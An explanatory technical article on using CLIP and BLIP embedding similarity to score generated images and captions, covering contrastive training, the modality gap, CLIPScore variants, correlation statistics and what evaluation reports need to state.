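# Scoring Generated Images and Text with CLIP and BLIP Embedding Similarity

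## What the encoders are and how their outputs are compared

CLIP and BLIP are neural networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, and Salesforce released BLIP in January 2022 and BLIP-2 a year later. OpenAI wanted to train a vision model on captions from the web instead of on categories that people had labelled by hand (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Researchers later began using these networks for scoring, and they now routinely report how close an image's list is to a text's list as a measure of how well a generated image fits its prompt, or a generated caption its image. The best-known version of this score is *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which is the cosine similarity of the two lists, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by a constant.

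### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The list of numbers is an embedding, and the part of the model that produces it is an encoder. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, which work separately. In ViT-B/32, the version that Hessel and colleagues used, the image encoder takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cuts it into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and passes them through 12 layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It outputs a single embedding of 512 numbers. The text encoder is also a 12-layer transformer. It takes word fragments from a vocabulary of about 49,000 and also outputs 512 numbers, so the two embeddings line up position by position.

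Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by their direction. Multiply them position by position, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, an invented image embedding (2, 1, 2) and caption embedding (1, 2, 2) have entry-by-entry products of 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. Both lengths are √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. A different caption embedding, (2, −2, −1), also has length 3, but its products with the image embedding are 4, −2 and −2. These add up to 0, so the cosine is 0 and the two embeddings are at right angles. Embeddings that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and those that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

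Doubling the image embedding to (4, 2, 4) doesn't change the cosine, because the sum of the products and the embedding's length both double. CLIP uses this property to rescale every embedding to length 1, so that the cosine equals the sum of the products (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Mind the Gap*).

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two embeddings. A high score is evidence that the inputs match only to the extent that training has led the encoders to place matching inputs in similar directions.

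### How CLIP's training works

According to Hessel and colleagues, OpenAI gathered 400 million image-caption pairs by running 500,000 search queries and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on these pairs in batches of 32,768.

For a batch of N image-caption pairs, the encoders compute N image embeddings, x₁ to x_N, and N caption embeddings, y₁ to y_N. The cosine similarities between them form a grid with a row for each image and a column for each caption. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and all the other cells are mismatches, more than a billion of them in a batch of 32,768.

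As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) treats each row as a set of competing scores for the captions. Divide every cosine in the row by a number τ, the temperature. Exponentiate the results, then divide each by the row's total, and the row becomes a set of probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that lands on the right caption, averaged over the images:

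L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

A second loss does the same down the columns, with one caption and N candidate images:

L(text→image) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ/τ) ]

Training adjusts both encoders to lower the average of the two losses. It is called contrastive because each true pair is scored relative to mismatched pairs.

The method would barely work without the temperature. For example, if a photograph of a dog on grass has cosines of 0.30 with "a dog on grass", 0.28 with "a dog on sand" and 0.20 with "a red car", then τ = 1 gives probabilities of 35%, 34% and 31%, close to a blind guess, and the row adds 1.06 to the loss. CLIP learns its temperature, and Liang and colleagues give the final value as 1/100, which multiplies every cosine by 100. The scores become 30, 28 and 20, so a cosine lead of only 0.02 gives the right caption a probability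 of 88%, against 12% for the second caption and almost nothing for the third. The row then adds only 0.13 to the loss.

Adding 0.5 to every cosine in the grid doesn't change the loss, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Training therefore depends on how much higher the right caption's cosine is than the wrong captions' cosines, not on its absolute value. The loss can be low even when images and texts sit in separate regions of the space. Liang and colleagues found this separation in CLIP and named it the modality gap.

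Later models mostly keep the two-encoder design. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) lists the main ones: OpenCLIP, which scales training to billions of pairs; SigLIP, which replaces the competition along rows and columns with a separate yes-or-no decision for each cell; and SigLIP 2, which combines several losses.

### What a low loss does not require

The loss is low when each image lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, so what the encoders learn depends on those other captions. If an image shows a dog and the other captions describe a car, a bowl of soup and a football match, the word "dog" is enough to match the image to its caption, and the encoders gain nothing by also representing the dog's colour or the ground it stands on. *Synthesize, Diagnose, and Optimize* (2023) attributes the weak results of such models on fine distinctions to random batches, whose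 items differ so much that nouns and object categories are enough to match them.

Larger batches contain mismatched examples that are harder to tell from the correct match, which is why, as *LeVLJEPA* (2026) notes, CLIP-style training typically uses batches in the tens of thousands. But web captions rarely include the details needed to distinguish similar images. *SuperCLIP* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counted word combinations in 10 million captions from a standard training set. A man and a newspaper appeared together in 333 captions, only 6 of which also mentioned whether the man was real or a statue. A bear and a river appeared together in 219, only 2 of which also mentioned whether the bear was in or out of the water. At the rate of 6 in 10 million, about one in a hundred batches of 16,000 pairs would contain such a newspaper caption, and batches with both a real man and a statue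 would be rarer still.

More detailed captions do not solve the problem by themselves. *TIPSv2* (2026) reports that training only on long, rich captions worked less well than expected, because the detail makes each caption so easy to pick out of the batch that the resulting encoders are weaker. Alternating at random between detailed and simple captions worked better.

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, took image-caption data with five captions per picture and added a meaningless identifier to each picture and its captions. An encoder could then match pairs by reading the identifier alone. Both a small model trained from scratch and a fine-tuned CLIP mostly did this, and two known remedies helped only partly. Ordinary photographs have no such identifiers, so the experiment does not measure how much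 a standard CLIP ignores. It shows that contrastive training can succeed even when the embeddings omit much of what the captions describe.

The loss has no term for beauty or realism. Some web captions call a picture stunning or blurry, and the encoders can learn such words if they help match pairs. But a generated picture of a waving woman with six fingers may still lie nearer to "a woman waving" than to any of thousands of other captions, which is all the loss requires.

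In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same data. DINO is an image encoder trained without captions. CLIP's embeddings captured object categories and text, while DINO's responded more to colours and styles. Since the architecture and data were the same, the difference comes from the training method.

### BLIP and BLIP-2

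Like CLIP, BLIP is trained contrastively and can score an image and a text by cosine similarity. It also has a matching head that judges the two together, and it can write captions. BLIP-2 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) keeps all three abilities but takes less compute to train, because it freezes an existing image encoder and an existing language model and trains a small network between them, the Q-Former. The Q-Former uses 32 learned query vectors to condense the image encoder's output (257 rows of 1,024 numbers in one version) into 32 rows of 768.

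BLIP-2 computes the cosine score by comparing the text embedding with each of the 32 outputs and keeping the highest value. The score can therefore be high even if only one output is close to the text embedding.

A cosine score compares an image and a text only after each has been reduced to an embedding. The matching head instead passes the queries and the words through the same attention layers, so each word can influence which parts of the image information count, and vice versa. A classifier with two classes, match and mismatch, then scores each of the 32 query outputs, and the scores are averaged. Li and colleagues trained the head on hard negatives, which are mismatched pairs that resemble true ones, so that nouns alone are less often enough to tell a match from a mismatch. This comes closer to testing detail than anything in CLIP's training. The matching head is slower when there are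 many combinations to check. Comparing 1,000 images with 1,000 captions takes CLIP 2,000 encoder runs, while a matching head has to process a million pairs.

The head outputs a probability between 0 and 1, which is on a different scale from cosine similarity. A "BLIP score" in a paper is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which of the two it reports.

To write captions, BLIP-2 passes the 32 outputs to the frozen language model as if they were the opening words of a text, and the language model continues from there. This also makes it possible to score a generated image indirectly, by captioning it and comparing the caption with the prompt.

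BLIP-2 was developed partly using CLIP. Li and colleagues tried two image encoders, one of which was CLIP's own. For each web image, they also generated ten captions, ranked these and the original by CLIP similarity, and kept the top two as training text. Agreement between BLIP-2 and CLIP scores is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between scores from two unrelated models.

### What "quality" can mean

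Someone who calls a generated image good may mean that it fully shows what its prompt asks for (prompt alignment), that it could pass for a photograph (realism), or that they like looking at it (aesthetic appeal). If the prompt asks for two cats on a red sofa, an image with only one cat fails on alignment, however lovely it is.

An image generator can do better on some of these qualities than on others. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) reports human ratings of alignment, plausibility, realism and aesthetics for images generated from 400 prompts. The LongCat-Image generator matched Qwen-Image on alignment and plausibility, scored higher on realism and scored slightly lower on aesthetics. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) divides the categories further, with composition, colour harmony and human anatomy all under aesthetics. One model scored 76.94 for colour harmony and 23.46 for anatomy.

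Automatic scorers are divided in a similar way. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) lists CLIPScore among the measures of alignment, whereas the LAION Aesthetic scorer rates a picture without regard to its prompt. Human ratings often combine alignment with image quality. The rating guide in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a single mark from 1 to 5 to cover sharpness, beauty and fit to the prompt. An alignment score that correlates weakly with such marks may still measure alignment well.

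When captions are scored, the image is fixed and the text is judged. A caption can be correct but incomplete. "A dog" is correct for a photograph of two dogs chasing a ball on a beach. "Two dogs chase a blue ball on a beach at sunset" is far more complete, but wrong if the ball is red. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between precision and coverage. Hessel and colleagues cite earlier work in which people often preferred correctness to detail, though they add that blind and low-vision users of social media differ on this. Raters for *MONET* (2026), a dataset of captioned images, were asked to judge whether a caption faithfully described what was visible and whether it mentioned things that were not there.

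The cosine similarity between an image and a text is the same whether a machine generated the image or the text, so it doesn't reflect how the two tasks differ. An image that includes an object not mentioned in a short prompt may still be a good response to that prompt, but a caption that mentions an object missing from the image is false.

### Measuring agreement with people

Studies that check a score against human ratings mostly report one of four statistics. Suppose four images have scores of 0.20, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.32, and people gave them average ratings of 1, 3, 2 and 5.

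Pearson's correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Here it is 0.83. If the fourth score were 0.60, the correlation would rise to 0.91, although the order of the images would be the same.

Spearman's correlation replaces each value by its rank and then computes Pearson's correlation on the ranks. The scores rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and the ratings rank 1, 3, 2, 4, so the correlation is 0.80 with or without the jump in the fourth score.

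Kendall's correlation is the share of item pairs that are in the same order in the score's ranking and the raters' ranking, minus the share that are in opposite orders. The four images form six pairs, and only the second and third images are in opposite orders, so the correlation is 5/6 − 1/6 ≈ 0.67.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the item people preferred gets the higher score. Random guessing would get 50% on average. Here the accuracy is five pairs out of six, or 83%.

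The same four images thus yield 0.83, 0.80, 0.67 and 83%, so a lower Kendall value in one paper does not necessarily mean a worse result than a higher Spearman value in another. When there are no ties, pairwise accuracy equals Kendall's value plus 1, divided by 2. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* gives the example of a Kendall value of 0.60, which means that 80% of pairs agree and 20% do not.

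Ratings on a short scale produce many ties, and two common versions of Kendall's statistic, tau-b and tau-c, correct for them differently. Hessel and colleagues use one or the other depending on the dataset. They also multiply the result by 100, so a 50 in their tables is a correlation of 0.50, which means the metric and the human ratings agree on the order of roughly three pairs in four. Their pairwise accuracies come from pairs of captions that 48 people had compared. The majority's choice counts as correct, and if the metric gives both captions the same score, one is picked at random.

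## Computing the score

Scoring with embedding similarity takes six steps: choose the image and text to compare, choose the encoder, prepare both inputs, compute the score, average it over many pairs and report it. Computing the score takes a line or two of code, but choices made in the other steps can change the score and sometimes the ranking of images or systems.

### Choosing the pair

The score compares a generated image with the prompt that produced it, or a generated caption with the image it describes. It is easy to pair them incorrectly in code. In *Chameleon*, Sanyal and Chinchali (2026) tested ways of compressing image generators by storing their numbers at lower precision, and generated 24,576 images from the captions of COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The generating code shuffled the captions, but an early version of the scoring code did not, so it compared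 each image with an unrelated caption.

When the images were scored against the wrong captions, the cosines clustered near 0.075 and ranked the systems in the wrong order. In one experiment, two of the twenty variants had produced badly damaged images, yet they received the highest scores. With the right captions they received the lowest, 0.229 and 0.159, while the other variants scored between 0.256 and 0.267.

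Mismatched images and texts can be caught by shuffling the texts and scoring again. If the shuffled pairs score about as high as the original pairs, the pairing is broken. Matching files by name also helps. *clip score*, a command-line tool on GitHub, takes a folder of images and a folder of texts and requires each pair to share a file name.

Some systems rewrite the prompt before generating the image, so a report has to specify which version it scored the image against. *EPIG* (Othmen, Landolsi and Ben Romdhane, 2026), for example, adds emotional descriptions to the prompt. Scoring the image against the original prompt tests whether the requested content survived, while scoring it against the enriched prompt tests whether the generator followed the additions.

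### Choosing the encoder

The original CLIPScore uses the ViT-B/32 encoder, where B means the "base" network size and 32 is the width of each image patch in pixels. ViT-L/14 is a larger network with 14-pixel patches, so it divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches, compared with 49 for ViT-B/32.

These names do not fully identify a model. For example, MetaCLIP, a CLIP-style family from Meta, includes two ViT-L/14 models for 224-pixel images, one trained on 400 million image-text pairs and the other on 2.5 billion. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists them separately, alongside newer encoders such as MetaCLIP 2, SigLIP 2 and Meta's PE. It ranks encoders by how well they serve as the visual part of a language model, so its ranking is not evidence of which one scores images best.

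The safest way to identify an encoder is by its checkpoint, the saved set of trained weights. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) lists full checkpoint names, such as openai/clip-vit-base-patch32 and google/siglip2-base-patch16-224. Example code often loads a different encoder from the one originally used. For example, the CLIPScore example in the documentation for TorchMetrics, a popular library of evaluation measures, loads ViT-B/16.

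Two checkpoints can rank the same pair of images differently for a given text. *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares two images generated from the caption "A group of zebras grazing in the grass." OpenAI's CLIP models gave the higher score to an image with green land but no grass. A checkpoint from Jina AI was the only one tested that ranked the other image higher, matching human preference.

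Cai and colleagues then used the Jina checkpoint for all their scores. They call the zebra case representative but do not report how often the checkpoints disagreed, or how often each one matched human judgement. The case shows that the ranking can depend on the checkpoint, but it is weak evidence that Jina's is better in general. Anyone who picks an encoder by checking it against human preference should do so before comparing systems, so that the results cannot influence the choice.

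SigLIP, the CLIP-like model trained on yes-or-no decisions, is another option. *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) compared a SigLIP ViT-L/16 with a CLIP ViT-L/14 on panoramic images, some altered so that they no longer matched their text. CLIP's scores reflected the mismatch, while SigLIP scored the original and altered images similarly. The models differ in training data as well as method, and panoramas are unusual inputs, so the result does not rule out SigLIP for ordinary pictures. But it does show that a stronger or newer encoder needs its own test before it replaces CLIP as a scorer.

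Some encoder substitutions matter less than others. OpenAI released two versions of ViT-L/14, for 224-pixel and 336-pixel images. *un²CLIP* (2025) combined the image encoder of one with the text encoder of the other, and the hybrids classified images about as well as the originals, so the two embedding spaces are closely aligned. But classification depends only on which label scores highest, so the experiment does not show that the two versions give the same cosine similarity for the same image and text.

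### Preparing the image and the text

CLIP's default preprocessing shrinks the image until its shorter side is 224 pixels, crops it to the central square and rescales the colour values. The crop removes nothing from a square image, but an image of 1,344 by 768 pixels shrinks to 392 by 224 and keeps only the middle 57% of its width. If the prompt asks for a lighthouse on the far left, the crop may remove it before the image reaches the encoder. Squashing the whole image into a square or padding it with blank borders would keep the lighthouse but change the score of every non-square image.

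Shrinking removes detail too. At 224-pixel input, a sign 40 pixels wide in a 1,024 by 1,024 image shrinks to less than 9 pixels. Each ViT-B/32 patch then covers an area about 146 pixels across in the original image, compared with about 43 pixels for ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input. ViT-L/14 is therefore a better choice when prompts ask for small objects, but neither model's score can reflect detail lost in shrinking.

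CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens (words or word fragments) of text. Two of these mark the beginning and end, which leaves room for roughly 55 to 60 English words. Many current prompts are longer. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) used ViT-B/32 to score 22,000 images, each against a real caption and an altered version of it. The captions averaged 150 words, and in 43% of the pairs the alteration came after the cut-off, so both captions received the same score.

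Software may cut long text without warning. OpenAI's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, stops with an error when a text is too long, unless the user turns on truncation. An evaluation script on Hugging Face, also called *clip score*, turns it on. Anyone scoring long prompts should count the tokens first and either report how many prompts exceeded the limit or use a model that accepts longer text.

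Hessel and colleagues put "A photo depicts" in front of every caption, which slightly improved agreement with human ratings. "A photo of" also worked well. They were scoring captions of photographs, and the prefix fits less well when the prompt asks for an oil painting or a logo. It also uses some of CLIP's 77-token limit. *When the Judge Acts* (2026), which used CLIP similarity to pick the best of several generated images, embedded each prompt as written, confirmed that all prompts fitted the limit, and kept CLIP's default resizing and cropping.

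An evaluator should use the same wording for every system in a comparison. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that CLIP's text encoders do worse than language models such as BERT on tests of language understanding, so two phrasings that mean the same to a person may have different embeddings.

### CLIPScore and RefCLIPScore

For an image embedding v and a caption embedding c, Hessel and colleagues define

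CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

A cosine of 0.30 gives a CLIPScore of 0.75. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine and added the clipping at zero as a precaution. They chose the weight of 2.5 because their cosines mostly ranged from about 0 to 0.4, which the weight stretches to about 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.45 would give 1.125, and the theoretical maximum is 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out, so the score is not a percentage or a probability.

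Hessel and colleagues fitted the weight to ViT-B/32 and warned that larger models could have a different distribution of cosine similarities. In 2021, the whole procedure scored about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card.

RefCLIPScore is for captions of images that already have human-written captions, called references. CLIP's text encoder embeds the candidate caption and each reference. The reference similarity is the highest cosine between the candidate and any reference, or zero if that cosine is negative. RefCLIPScore is the harmonic mean of the reference similarity and the CLIPScore. The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab / (a + b), which stays closer to the smaller number than an ordinary average does.

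Suppose that a caption has a cosine of 0.30 with the image, and cosines of 0.85 and 0.70 with two references. The CLIPScore is 0.75 and the best reference similarity is 0.85, so

RefCLIPScore = 2 × 0.75 × 0.85 / (0.75 + 0.85) ≈ 0.80

The weight of 2.5 does not change how CLIPScore ranks captions, because it multiplies every score by the same number. It can change RefCLIPScore rankings, because it applies to the image cosine but not to the reference similarity. For example, suppose caption A has an image cosine of 0.30 and a best reference similarity of 0.60, while caption B has 0.25 and 0.90. With the weight, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.74. Without it, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.39, so the order flips. Text-to-text cosines are usually much higher than image-to-text cosines, and Hessel and colleagues kept the weight in RefCLIPScore to give the two quantities roughly equal influence.

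### One cosine, several numbers

Papers report the same cosine on different scales, often under the same name. For a cosine of 0.30:

- *Unifying Vision-Language Latents for Zero-label Image Caption Enhancement* (2025) defines CLIPScore as the plain cosine, which gives 0.30.
- Sanyal and Chinchali multiply the cosine by 100, which they describe as the convention, and would report 30.
- *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which concerns descriptions of traffic scenes, keeps the original weight, which gives 0.75.

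The script on Hugging Face mixes conventions by keeping the prefix "A photo depicts" but setting the weight to 1.0. Other papers use scales that are harder to identify. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports average CLIPScores between 3.1 and 3.4 for several image generators. These values exceed the original definition's maximum of 2.5, but they would be consistent with cosines of 0.31 to 0.34 multiplied by 10.

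Scores from different encoders are not comparable, even after conversion to the same scale. Sanyal and Chinchali report scores of 25.7 to 26.9 with ViT-L/14. Cai and colleagues, who also used COCO captions, report about 31 to 35 with the Jina checkpoint. The two papers tested different generators, so the published scores don't show whether the gap comes from better images, the encoder or both.

### What "BLIP score" can mean

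The name "BLIP score" covers at least three procedures, which differ in cost and in what they can detect.

The contrastive cosine works as it does in CLIP. It needs one run of the image encoder and one of the text encoder. Users can store and reuse the embeddings, so scoring ten captions of one image takes only one run of the image encoder. The score can reveal that an image and a text have different subjects, but it may not reflect details.

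The matching-head probability requires a joint run for every image-text pair, but scoring usually involves one text per image, so 1,000 generated images need only 1,000 joint runs. *LLMScore* (2023) uses both BLIP-2 outputs and describes the matching head as the one that captures fine-grained similarity. Because the head is a yes-or-no classifier, as *HNC* (2026) notes, a probability of 0.9 is its confidence that the pair matches, not the share of the prompt that the image shows.

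The third procedure has BLIP write a caption for the generated image and then compares that caption with the prompt, usually by the cosine of their text embeddings. It is the slowest of the three, since BLIP generates the caption one token at a time and a text encoder then processes both texts. A person can read the caption to see what the score depends on, but the score only reflects content that the caption mentions. If the prompt asks for a cat in a red hat beside a dog, and BLIP writes "a cat and a dog", the generator may have left out the hat or BLIP may have failed to mention it.

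This weakness grows with the number of subjects in the prompt. *Divide, Evaluate, and Refine* (2023) reported the three procedures separately. Caption comparison agreed with human ratings about as well as the paper's own method when prompts had two subjects, but its agreement dropped significantly as the number rose towards five. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) still uses the ambiguous name. It describes BLIP as a comparison between generated captions and the input text, but lists the measure in its results as "BLIP2".

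*Improving Image Captioning Descriptiveness by Ranking and LLM-based Fusion* (2023) defines a fourth version, also called "BLIPScore", as the mean of the cosine and the matching probability. Cosines usually vary much less than probabilities, so the matching probability can account for most of the difference between two scores. For example, a caption with a cosine of 0.32 and a probability of 0.95 scores 0.635, while one with a cosine of 0.28 and a probability of 0.55 scores 0.415. The matching probability contributes 0.20 of the 0.22 difference.

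### Averaging

A system's score is the mean of its scores over all image-text pairs. The individual scores are also worth saving, because they allow a prompt-by-prompt comparison of two systems. Repro's *Hessel et al. (2021)*, a packaged version of the original CLIPScore code, returns both the mean and the individual scores. It also warns that results may differ slightly between a CPU and a GPU.

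Image generators start from random noise, so a second run with the same prompts gives a slightly different mean. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, generated 600 images per run and repeated each experiment five times. On the ×100 scale, the unmodified generator scored 29.90 ± 0.15 and their method, when balancing gender, scored 30.08 ± 0.05. Without the spread, a reader could mistake the gain of 0.18 for a clear improvement. Similarly, Sanyal and Chinchali calibrated the same compressed generator twice, and the two versions scored 26.58 and 26.72 on 5,000 images each.

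### What a report must state

Papers from 2026 still use CLIP similarity for several purposes. Sanyal and Chinchali use it to check that compressed generators still follow their prompts. Kim and colleagues use it to check that images still match their prompts after a change meant to reduce gender and racial bias, and also report CLIP-I, which compares images with images. Othmen and colleagues use it as evidence that adding emotion to ten test prompts preserved the content. *When the Judge Acts* uses it as a baseline for judge models.

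The amount of detail that papers give about the computation varies. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026), a study of the metrics themselves, is a good model. Its authors used the same crop resolution, colour normalisation and tokenizer throughout, and recorded the encoders, image identifiers, random seeds and exact scripts. For someone else to reproduce a score, a report needs to state:

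- **Encoder:** the full checkpoint name, and the library that loaded it.
- **Text:** whether the score used the original or a rewritten prompt, any prefix, and how many texts exceeded the token limit and what happened to them.
- **Image:** the size of the generated images, the encoder's input resolution, and whether the code cropped, squashed or padded them.
- **Formula:** the weight, any clipping at zero, and the scale of the published number. For RefCLIPScore, also the number of references per image. For BLIP, which of the procedures above.
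- **Sample:** the prompt set, the number of prompts, the number of images per prompt, and how the code matched images to texts.
- **Spread:** the number of random seeds, and how much the mean varied between them.
- **Code and hardware:** the scoring script, and whether it ran on a CPU or a GPU.

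## Reading the number

With CLIP, an image and a well-matched caption usually have a cosine similarity of about 0.3, although the maximum is 1. This is an angle of about 73 degrees, so even a good caption's embedding points in a rather different direction from the image's. Still, 0.3 is near the top of the 0 to 0.4 range that Hessel and colleagues observed with ViT-B/32.

### Why good matches score so low

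Part of the reason is the modality gap, the separation of image and text embeddings into two regions. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, averaged the images and the texts separately, and found a distance of 0.82 between the two averages. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) reports that two COCO images, or two COCO captions, generally have a higher cosine similarity with each other than an image has with a caption.

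The gap between the centres of the image and text embeddings accounts for about half of the shortfall from a cosine of 1. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 × (1 − cosine), so a matched pair with a cosine of 0.30 has a squared distance of 1.40. Over many pairs, the average squared distance is the squared gap plus the average that would remain if the two centres coincided. The squared gap is 0.82² ≈ 0.67, and the other 0.73 comes from differences between individual images and their captions.

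Each region is also narrow, which Liang and colleagues call the cone effect. The average cosine between any two embeddings was 0.47 in CLIP's image network and 0.51 in its text network, whereas random directions in 512 dimensions have cosines close to 0. Untrained networks have even narrower cones, so training isn't the cause. The average was 0.99 in an image network with random weights, and cones appeared even when the inputs were random noise. Liang and colleagues traced the effect to the non-linear steps between layers. They proved that a random layer followed by ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, very probably increases the cosine between two vectors. Each set of random starting weights produces a different cone, so the embeddings from CLIP's two encoders are already separated before training begins.

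### Why training leaves the gap open

Liang and colleagues tested whether closing the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings would lower its training loss. They moved the two sets of embeddings towards each other and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82, but at higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. They then trained two small models from scratch. One started with a gap of 1.19 and ended at 1.30, and the other started at 0.04 and ended at 0.75, so both the starting weights and the training contribute to the gap.

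Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) argued in *It's Not a Modality Gap* that contrastive training is enough on its own to create the gap. They replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder, aligned the two cones before training, and used pairs of identical images, so there were no mismatched pairs and only one kind of input. After training on 2,048 images until the loss reached zero, a simple classifier could tell which encoder had produced an embedding with 100% accuracy, up from 50% before training. But the distance between the two encoders' average embeddings grew only to 0.06. The experiment shows that training can separate the encoders' outputs, but not that it produces a gap as wide as CLIP's.

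In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) found a much wider gap in a similar test. They trained two encoders with identical starting weights on pictures of handwritten digits, and the gap was 0.75 at a temperature of 0.01 but only 0.07 at 0.09. Their theory also explains why CLIP's scores span such a narrow range. If a wrong caption has a cosine of 0.30 with an image and the right one has 0.28, this adds 2.13 to the loss at a temperature of 0.01. Moving the cosines to 0.295 and 0.285 leaves the ranking wrong but cuts the loss to 1.31. If the right caption were ahead by 0.02, halving the difference in the same way would raise the loss only from 0.13 to 0.31. When the encoders can't avoid some mistakes, training can therefore lower the total loss by pulling all the cosines towards their average. The cosines of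 matched pairs then stay well below 1, and the texts form a tight cluster far from each image.

In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) show how training changes an untrained model's two tight clusters, one of images and one of texts. Early training shrinks each cluster along the line between them, until all images have about the same position on that line and all texts have another. Under certain conditions, the forces along the line then cancel out, and training aligns images with texts only in the other directions. The loss can still fall almost to zero.

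Yi and colleagues disagree that the loss favours a gap. They proved that its minimum has no gap even if each modality stays in a cone, and that a gap remains if images and texts have collapsed into different lower-dimensional subspaces. Their proofs describe a fully minimised loss with unlimited data, while the other two theories describe training that stops short of this. Chowers and colleagues produced gaps in simulations without such collapse, so collapse can't be the only cause. The dispute is still open, but none of these accounts requires a cosine near 1 for a good match.

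The gap can change a lot while the encoders rank captions just as well. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with the usual loss and with a version in which some of the mismatched pairs were two images or two texts. The gap was 0.88 with the usual loss and 0.12 with the modified one, but both models ranked the right caption first for about 76% of images. Raising the temperature to 0.7 also closed the gap, but the model then ranked the right caption first for 50% of images. A model that gives matched pairs higher scores is therefore not necessarily better at matching.

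Chowers and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a wider gap between image and text embeddings makes it more likely that a small disturbance of the embeddings will change which caption is closest. Changing the wording around the class name can reduce the accuracy of models with this gap by more than 6%. In one case, CLIP correctly ranked "dog" above "frog" with the wording "a photo of a", but ranked "frog" higher with "photograph of the".

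### Which differences count

Small differences in cosine can matter because CLIP's temperature is low. If an image has cosines of 0.28 and 0.25 with two captions, dividing the 0.03 difference by a temperature of 0.01 gives 3. The first caption is therefore e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as the second, and their probabilities are about 95% and 5%. When scores are reported as cosines multiplied by 100, each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

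These percentages only divide the probability between the two captions, so cosines of 0.08 and 0.05 would give the same 95% and 5% even if neither caption fitted the image. They also don't predict how many people would prefer the first caption, because CLIP learned its temperature by matching web images to their captions.

The loss also never directly compares the cosine of one image and its caption with the cosine of a different image and its caption, so nothing in training puts those two numbers on a common scale.

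Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, break the cosine down in a way that shows what goes wrong. In CLIP and SigLIP encoders, they found that a single direction accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and the average text. Let a be the average position of images along that direction and b the average position of texts. If a particular image lies at a + r and a particular text at b + s, then

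cosine = ab + a·s + b·r + r·s + (similarity in all other directions)

The term ab is the same for every pair under one encoder, a·s depends only on the text, and b·r depends only on the image. The terms that cancel depend on what is being compared:

| Comparison | Constant (ab) | Text term (a·s) | Image term (b·r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two captions for one image | cancels | differs | cancels |
| Two images for one prompt | cancels | cancels | differs |
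| Different images with different prompts | cancels | differs | differs |
| One image and text under two encoders | differs | differs | differs |

The text term can affect the result even for captions of the same image, because it gives some captions a higher score with nearly every image. Sharma and Saxena removed the effect of the images' average position in classification tests, where class names serve as the captions. This changed 27% of the predictions and lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%, so the text term helped more often than it hurt.

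Scores from different prompts are hard to compare because both the text and image terms vary. An image that scores 0.31 with its prompt doesn't necessarily follow that prompt more closely than an image that scores 0.27 with a different prompt. The same problem affects correlations with human ratings when they pool scores from different prompts. Comparing two generators' average scores on the same prompts is safer, because each text term appears in both averages and cancels in their difference.

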